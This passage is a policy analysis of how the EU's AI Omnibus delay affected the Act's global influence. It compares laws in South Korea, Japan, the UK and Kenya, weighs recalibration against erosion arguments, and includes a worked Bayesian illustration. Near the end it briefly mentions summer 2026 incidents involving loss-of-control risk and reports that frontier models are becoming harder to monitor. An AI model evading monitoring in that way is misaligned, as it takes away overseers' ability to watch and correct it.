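Brazil has also borrowed selectively from other EU laws. Kamath and Teevan report in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* that it dropped a bill modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act after wide criticism. It then drew on Germany, Japan and the UK for a narrower proposal that would give new powers to its existing competition authority. This resembles the selective copying that Crum expects for AI.

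South Korea has gone furthest. It completed its law eleven months before the Commission's proposal, and the law took effect two months after the proposal, so Korea had duties on high-impact systems in force while the EU was postponing its equivalent. The law also has a class for very powerful models, but it is narrower than the EU's. To belong to it, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations therefore falls outside the Korean class, although the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk.

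The Korean law does not name weapons or loss of control as risks to assess. It also does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, though a draft rule for the largest models was out for consultation in the summer of 2026. The maximum fine is ₩30 million, about €21,000 by CEPA's conversion, while the EU's fixed maximum is €15 million, about 700 times as high. The Korean fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law depends on companies' willingness to comply and on officials' power to order changes.

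Korea has also been cautious about enforcement, putting guidance ahead of punishment in the law's first year, according to 심 (2026) in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The article presents this as a model for other countries, but the praise comes from Amazon's cloud business, which benefits from light regulation. Six months after the law took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry still had doubts about the criteria for a high-impact system. Meanwhile, new amendments required public bodies to consider AI products first when buying.

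*EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Korean industry expected little extra effect at home when the EU's enforcement powers began in August, because Korea's own law was already in force. Companies selling abroad still had to prepare. Korea's duties now rest on its own law, so a weaker AI Act would not remove them.

Japan took little from the AI Act. Its government says its approach avoids "excessive regulation", and it relied on non-binding principles and guidelines for years before its AI law. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law.

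In June 2026, the month the EU adopted the Omnibus, Japan issued a new version of its guideline for government purchases of generative AI. Suppliers must show that a system has passed certain checks before release, and again after a major update to the model. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The mapping includes a similar case from the United Arab Emirates, where a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The 22% figure reflects only the legal form of the rules, so companies may feel bound by more of them than it suggests.

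**United Kingdom.** The sample includes sixteen UK documents with 44 provisions on general-purpose AI. Twelve provisions are binding, all of them in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The UK relies instead on its AI Security Institute, whose testing is among the most advanced of any government. The institute has no statutory powers and tests only models that companies choose to submit. Its approach to testing, published in February 2024, is one of only two documents in the sample that call for human uplift trials, along with the EU's Code.

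**Kenya.** A bill reached Kenya's Senate in February 2026, three months after the Commission proposed its delay. It would require providers to assess their AI, and it would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit auditors. The European delay did not stop Kenyan legislators from proposing strict rules. But the bill was still in committee in July, and enforcing it would be much harder than proposing it.

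Kenyan companies have to deal with the AI Act in any case. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a company calculates in Nairobi and a European lender relies on. The Act may apply to the company directly. Even if it does not, the lender may write questions about testing and human oversight into the contract. This gives Kenya a commercial reason to stay close to European law, but mostly for high-risk uses such as lending, where the EU has postponed the Act's duties.

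### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers through domestic law. Frontier development happens in the United States and China, so other countries can only set conditions for entering their own markets. Leicht thinks this works best when few politicians are watching, because officials can build up compliance routines before opposition forms. The EU's privacy law benefited from that lack of attention, but in Leicht's view AI is now too prominent, and the American government too alert, for the same approach to work. If a European requirement became really burdensome, a developer could ask the American government for help.

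Leicht adds that the attempt does damage, because American politicians can dismiss safety proposals as European imports and governments elsewhere distrust advocates who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He would prefer that these countries prepare for AI's effects, for instance by defending themselves against misuse and protecting their economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

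The mapping supports Leicht's description of what governments do. Most of the rules it records apply to public agencies, online platforms, banks and other users of AI, and Schwab and colleagues remark that these countries already regulate in the way Leicht recommends. The mapping gives less support to the claim that they had no alternative. Apart from the EU and South Korea, hardly any of them has put a binding duty on a model developer, so there are few cases of a developer defying one. The dataset also can't show whether a government held back because it expected to lose to developers or because it preferred growth, since in both cases there is no rule to record.

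The EU is the main test of Leicht's prediction, but the test is still incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's formal questions in autumn 2026, and Anthropic applied its text watermark worldwide, but neither step was much of a burden. The prediction concerns burdensome demands, such as an order to delay a flagship model, and the Commission has made no such order public.

Leicht also concedes that the Act's weaknesses apply least to its rules for general-purpose models, and calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement them. The EU's transparency rules may still add little to California's if the Commission only collects reports. But the Commission can also demand access to a model or take it off the market, which California cannot do under SB 53.

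Leicht's July essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* addresses the problem of access. The first list of organisations allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos model included no company or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend it. Countries that depend on such models have reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies that supply them. This strengthens the case against regulating alone, but it is also an argument for acting together, since a developer can more easily do without one small market than several large ones.

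### What markets and joint action could add

Governments can act through their purchasing without passing a new law. Schwab and colleagues cite the view that if the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence before buying a system, developers everywhere would have a reason to produce that evidence. Japan's guideline, which calls for test results from suppliers and is neutral about where a model comes from, could serve as a starting point. Leicht objects to purchasing rules that favour domestic suppliers, because they cut a country off from the best models, but Schwab and colleagues found no such rule in their sample.

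A government could also use the EU's powers. Suppose Kenya kept a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and shared it with the AI Office. If several reports pointed to the same flaw in a model on sale in Europe, the office could demand an explanation or test the model. Kenya would have no power over the developer, but the developer might fix the flaw in a model that Kenyans also use. Schwab and colleagues warn that the richer partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda and the methods.

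Forethought, a research group, is more optimistic than Leicht about middle powers' leverage. It wants them to keep their economic and military weight and to insist on the same commercial terms for frontier AI as American companies get. The plan is meant to preserve access and independence, and would not by itself make anybody test a model more carefully. According to Reed, Leicht also proposes a joint project, in which allied democracies would build their own frontier models at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. If they succeeded, they would have a developer they could regulate under their own laws. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first looks, because Leicht mainly objects to countries using domestic law to pressure American companies.

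Kamath and Teevan, writing for the European think tank ECDPM, want the EU to make rules with partners instead of exporting them. They ask what countries such as Brazil, Kenya and India should think when the EU revises laws those countries have been adapting. They don't report that any of these governments has changed its plans, and point out that resistance to one-way European influence was growing long before the Omnibus. They propose that the EU work with India, Brazil and Japan on open technical protocols and standards, so that software carries out part of what the law requires.

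India's data protection law requires consent for each use of personal data, which people can give through a technical system of "consent managers". A program can check whether a person has agreed to a particular use, but checking automatically whether a model would help somebody make a weapon is much harder, because experts still disagree about the right tests and how much risk is acceptable. For frontier models, a realistic first step would be a common format for test reports, like the one Christoph proposes. Partners who helped design it would also have a stake in it that did not depend on the EU's timetable.

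### International bodies

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and by March 2026 the EU and 18 countries had signed it but none had ratified it. Signatories include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

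The EU could encourage others to ratify the treaty by doing so itself, but the treaty would do little for frontier safety. It covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues left it out of their mapping because it has no provisions on the particular risks of general-purpose models. It doesn't mention loss of control or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations.

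The G7's Hiroshima Process deals more directly with frontier AI. In 2023, under Japanese leadership, it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues consider it the first multilateral agreement to define its scope by what a system can do. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping belong to the group of countries that support the process. A country that has accepted its general commitments but has no detailed rules could take the details from the EU's Code without copying the AI Act into law. This would avoid the objections to the Act's complexity, but the result would still be voluntary.

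The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together national bodies that test AI. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have such an institute or office, but only the EU's AI Office can order a company to make changes based on what it finds. The others can publish a worrying result or raise it with the company.

Britain's institute has experienced testers but no legal powers, while the EU's AI Office has legal powers but will not have the EU's planned evaluation capacity until 2027. If the British institute found a dangerous ability in a model on sale in Europe and passed the result on, the AI Office could demand the developer's own tests and require a remedy. No other partner in the mapping could order a developer to act on the other institutes' findings, so those institutes have an interest in how firmly the Commission enforces its rules on models.

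## Recalibration or erosion: the arguments tested

Lawyers, researchers and campaigners disagree about how the Omnibus affected the EU's influence on AI rules. Some argue that the EU recalibrated by moving deadlines that many companies could not have met, while leaving the core of the AI Act alone. Others argue that it eroded the reputation that had made foreign companies and governments take its rules seriously. Both sides mostly argue about the Act as a whole, and some of their arguments look different when applied to frontier models.

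### The case for recalibration

Soon after the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, the law firm Lewis Silkin summed up this reading as "calibration, not capitulation". The firm considers the changes to the AI Act mostly procedural. Standards and guidance were unfinished, and national authorities still had to hire and train staff, so little enforcement would have happened in the first months. Under the GDPR, too, large penalties came only after investigations had matured. If that is right, the EU gave up a period in which the high-risk duties would have gone largely unenforced.

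Even a critic of the delay, the independent researcher Marco Perugini, acknowledges in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the AI standards are late. The European standards bodies were due to deliver them in April 2025, but by June 2026 the EU had not listed any in its Official Journal, the step that gives a standard its legal effect. Certification can take another 9 to 24 months.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo means this as a criticism, not as agreement with Lewis Silkin that the changes do little damage. The same standards have to serve healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that works in one field may be close to meaningless in another. Waiting won't fix that, or produce more organisations qualified to certify a product under several EU laws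 at once. A manufacturer that gets its standard in January 2027 and needs the full 24 months for certification would finish in January 2029, five months after the new deadline for AI in regulated products.

The missing standards therefore justify a delay only if the EU uses the time to finish them and fix the design. The campaign group The Good Lobby says the real test is whether the EU does this.

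For frontier safety, it matters more that the duties on models kept their date. The law firm Skadden (2026) wrote in May that the EU was softening some obligations but that the core framework was intact and in places stronger. A sceptic could answer that the model duties survived only because they already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and that removing a duty is harder than postponing one. But the EU softened the AI literacy duty, which also already applied. European business leaders had also asked for a pause that included the model duties, and they got a delay only for the high-risk ones. The best evidence for recalibration is that the EU left the model duties alone when it had both a request to loosen them and a bill in which to do it.

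Another argument, which follows from the Elcano Royal Institute's point that a law has to be good to influence others, is that a workable law spreads better than an unworkable one. Its weak point is the assumption that the Omnibus made the Act more workable. The legal scholar Marco Almada doubts this because the changes hardly touch the main burdens on companies (*Mid-Spring Self-Promotion*, in the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, 2026).

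Raposo extends the complaint to models, objecting that only a few frontier developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. This does limited harm to frontier safety, because the duties are meant for those few developers. The Code, the most usable part of the model rules, was finished four months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so if those rules spread because they are practical, little of that will be due to the Omnibus.

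### The case for erosion

Critics of the Omnibus worry about what comes after it. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* concedes that extending deadlines is defensible when standards are missing, but argues that the EU is eroding credibility that took a decade to build. A second round of simplification is under way. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes a "fitness check" of the cumulative effect of the EU's digital laws, and the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, expects the Commission to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027.

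One reopening could plausibly lead to another. The Next Web cites Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's technology gap with the United States comes from fragmented capital markets, the lack of a true single digital market and harsh bankruptcy laws, rather than from strict digital rules. If Bradford is right, softer rules will not close the gap, and people who blame regulation for it can ask for more softening. They also have the money to lobby for it, as PISM cites a report that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier.

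Since the summer, most new demands concerning frontier models have been for stronger enforcement or stricter rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was too weak, and that other members proposed adding liability rules to the Act. In November, several campaign groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers, up to removing models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No official proposal to loosen the duties on models is publicly known. The fitness check could still produce one, because it covers all the digital laws together.

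Amber Sinha, who heads the digital rights group EDRi, says in *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that deregulation in one field weakens protection in others. A defence omnibus speeds up purchases of military and dual-use technology, and its national-security exemptions could let biometric surveillance avoid the AI Act's checks. An environmental omnibus relaxes the review of data centres. Changes to data protection would make it harder for workers to find out how an algorithm managed or dismissed them. Sinha argues that the EU has compromised its most distinctive asset, "regulatory trust", by accepting that its rules hold it back.

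These examples show that the AI Omnibus belongs to a larger campaign, which makes it harder to explain by delayed standards alone. But none of them involves the duties on model developers. The same officials could give way on environmental review and still insist that a developer test its model for weapons risk. Sinha assumes that trust lost in one field carries over to another, but that depends on what developers believe.

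A more concrete complaint is that delay encourages companies to wait. If one hiring-software firm had spent €1 million preparing for August 2026 and another had spent nothing, the delay would have rewarded the second, which could keep its money for 16 more months without breaking any rule. Both would then have a reason to hold back as the next deadline approached. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that the proposal alone was already slowing investment in compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance, although experts still saw advantages for firms that prepared early. PISM adds that European companies lost a predictable set of rules they had invested in.

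This is probably the best-supported part of the erosion case, but it concerns high-risk systems. A frontier developer's duties for a new model already apply, so it has no deadline to wait for and can only wait to see whether the Commission punishes anyone.

Almada's newsletter describes a harm that does not depend on how companies behave. It cites research by Renan Gadoni Canaan and Thales Bueno, who found that lawmakers outside Europe sometimes invoked EU law without wanting to copy it. When opponents claimed that regulation was impossible or would kill an industry, these lawmakers answered that if companies could comply with detailed rules in Europe, they could do so elsewhere. Almada expects opponents to reply, after the Omnibus, that "Europe tried that and regretted it", even though the EU changed the strictest rules before they started to apply.

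People outside the legislatures have begun to use this kind of argument. In June, the FII Institute (2026), the Saudi-based body that runs an annual investment forum, asked in an article whether being first to regulate AI had been the right race to win. According to Uuk, the *New York Times* reported in September, after more than 20 interviews, that a law once hailed as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. No government is known to have dropped a frontier AI bill for this reason, though, and American drafts kept advancing. Legislators can also cite California instead of the EU. California regulates frontier developers based there, so its law is better evidence against the claim that safety rules drive the industry away than a law from a region with few such companies.

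Perugini argues that the EU now loses whether it postpones its rules, which lets foreign companies decide how AI works in Europe, or enforces them, which exposes it to retaliation. The day after the Commission fined Google in July 2026, President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, the provision behind the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods. Such investigations usually take up to a year and can end in tariffs. Perugini expects that, if this pattern continues, Europe will keep its formal legal powers while others determine what AI systems do.

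The threat of retaliation is real, but if enforcing and retreating both count as a loss of sovereignty, nothing the Commission does could count against the theory. A more testable version would predict that retaliation makes the Commission stop enforcing. So far it hasn't, since the AI Office sent all its formal questions after Trump's announcement. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a stronger test, because sending questions commits the Commission to little.

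American pressure also mainly targets a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Perugini quotes the American official Jacob Helberg, who traced "90 percent of issues" in AI cooperation with the EU to that act.

### Does the delay make enforcement against frontier developers less credible?

Most of the erosion arguments rely on the EU losing credibility. A developer that sees the EU postpone one set of duties may conclude that the Commission won't enforce another. How confident it should be in that conclusion depends on why it thinks the EU postponed the first set.

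Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the Commission is soft and backs down whenever a rule becomes costly, and a 70% chance that it is firm. The developer puts the probability of a penalty for a breach at 2% if the Commission is soft and 25% if it is firm, or about 18% overall.

Then the EU postpones the high-risk duties. The developer would have expected this from a soft Commission with 90% probability. If it knows that the standards were missing, it would have expected the same from a firm one with 60% probability, so the delay reveals little. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance that the Commission is soft:

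(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

A developer that knows nothing about the standards might assume 10% instead of 60%. It would then raise its estimate of the chance that the Commission is soft to 79%. Finally, enforcement of the model duties starts on time. Either developer would give this a 40% probability under a soft Commission and 95% under a firm one.

| Expected probability of a penalty for breaching the model duties | Developer that knows the standards were missing | Developer that does not |
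|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 18% | 18% |
| After the high-risk delay | 16% | 7% |
| After enforcement on models starts on time | 20% | 11% |

The informed developer ends up expecting slightly more enforcement than at the start. The uninformed developer's estimate falls below 8.3%, the point at which it would stop paying for the €50 million compliance programme in the earlier example, and then recovers only part of the way. The numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on two things observers can check: whether people know why the EU delayed the high-risk duties, and whether they noticed that it did not delay the others.

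People who advise developers seem to treat the two layers separately. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative until August 2026. Mätzler reads the Office's first formal requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have assessed their models, drafted their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The technology press also covered the change separately. The day after the powers took effect, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the grace period was over.

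Writers for a broader audience often fail to distinguish the Act's layers of rules. CEPA called the Omnibus a proposal to pause implementation of the AI Act. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, listed general-purpose systems such as chatbots among the Act's high-risk uses, so a reader could easily conclude that the EU had postponed the duties on those systems too. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* told Americans that Europe had then "hit pause". Perugini says the transparency rules took effect on 2 August but omits the Commission's powers over models, which began the same day.

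If this pattern holds, the delay hurt the EU's reputation more among foreign politicians and commentators than among frontier developers, whose lawyers know which provisions apply to them. The Brussels effect would then weaken more de jure than de facto. This is a reasonable guess based on a handful of articles.

Statements from developers would be more useful, but no developer is known to have said that the high-risk delay changed how it expected models to be regulated. The developers' silence is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a company that had cut its compliance budget for this reason would be unlikely to announce it. A change in staffing or testing budgets soon after November 2025 would be stronger evidence, but only the companies have those records.

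Officials' promises deserve some caution too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Henna Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act in September 2025. The Commission proposed the delay two months later. Virkkunen had also stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, and they were not. But a developer that remembers this episode will give less weight to Virkkunen's statement in Dublin in October 2026, reported by Constantin, that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". The formal requests are better evidence, because sending them takes staff time and invites American complaints.

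Developers also have reasons to doubt enforcement that are unrelated to the Omnibus. The *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises cites tight budgets, too few staff and the exemption for testing before release. It also says that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. These weaknesses directly affect enforcement of the model duties, while the high-risk delay affects it only through what developers infer from the delay. If a frontier developer expects to escape a fine, the AI Office's small size is a more likely reason than the delay.

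### Was there much influence to lose?

Some scholars doubted the Act's global influence before anyone proposed to weaken it. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) argued in March 2025, eight months before the Omnibus proposal, that there were good reasons not to expect the Act to set a global standard. The later newsletter gives the reasons. The United States is much more openly hostile to EU rules than it was when the GDPR took effect, and some other countries push back against European models too. The EU promotes its approach through trade agreements, but other powers compete with it there. Governments can also choose between lighter and stricter templates, so the Act does not clearly meet Bradford's condition of strictness.

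The laws that other governments passed mostly support this, because hardly any of them copied the Act's rules for AI models, either before or after the Omnibus. This weakens both the erosion and the recalibration arguments. The EU cannot have lost much influence over foreign frontier AI laws if it had little to begin with, and making the Act more workable cannot retain many followers if it has few.

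The objection is less convincing for company practice, where the EU had some effect. Anthropic's worldwide text watermark and the inclusion of manipulation in its compliance framework both trace back to European rules. Almada's argument about political cover further weakens the objection, since a law can help foreign legislators even if they copy none of its text. The EU therefore had some influence to lose, though mostly of a kind that a comparison of statutes would not show.

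### Did the summer's incidents revive it?

Others think the EU's influence is growing again. An article in The Brussels Times argued this before the incidents of July 2026, but the Thomson Reuters Foundation data it used contain little information about frontier developers. The article also argues that the Act has "teeth" because fines can reach 7% of turnover, but that maximum applies to banned practices, not to breaches of the duties on models.

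The incidents are a better argument, because they happened a few weeks before the Commission could enforce rules that name loss of control as a risk. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn how they had changed their risk assessment and security in response to the incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A published answer to the first question would be the most direct evidence yet of what European enforcement achieves.

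The incidents have also helped the EU's diplomacy. Uuk reports that the EU backed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway led and 20 other countries signed. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections in November, when worries about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen is pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

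All this shows more demand for frontier rules, but not necessarily for the EU's. An agreement through the G7 would need terms that Washington accepts, and those may draw little from the AI Act. When Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators in September, for example, he did not mention that Europe already had similar rules, as Constantin points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026). The incidents made the European rules more relevant, but they also exposed the gap over testing before release.

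### What each position predicts

Evidence helps decide between the two positions only where their predictions differ. A shortage of fines in the first four months, for instance, is weak evidence for either, because Lewis Silkin's point about slow investigations applies to model developers too. The table compares the predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Subject | Recalibration predicts | Erosion predicts | Observed so far | Which position it fits |
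|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Model dates hold; high-risk duties start on the new dates | Model dates slip; the EU postpones the high-risk duties again | Enforcement on models began on time; the new high-risk dates are still ahead, and the Commission is drafting templates for them | Recalibration for models; open for high-risk systems |
| Use of powers | Questions lead to findings, and to penalties where there are breaches | Questions lead to nothing, especially for American companies | Several rounds of formal questions; investigations reportedly in preparation; no public fine | Both |
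| Signatories of the Code | Frontier developers stay | Frontier developers leave | The large signatories stayed; eight small companies disappeared from the list | Both, because staying costs little even if enforcement is weak |
| Company frameworks | Companies keep adding EU-style measures | Companies drop measures they no longer fear to drop | Fuller documents, but weaker promises to pause | Both; competition and California's law explain much of the change |
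| Foreign laws | Other governments keep borrowing from the Act | Bills stall, and opponents cite Europe's regret | Few laws on models before or after; American drafts advanced on domestic models; commentators call the Act a warning | Both, because there was little borrowing to begin with |
| Further amendments | The duties on models stay as they are | New proposals loosen them | No known proposal to loosen them; some members of Parliament want to add liability rules; fitness check due in early 2027 | Recalibration, until the fitness check reports |
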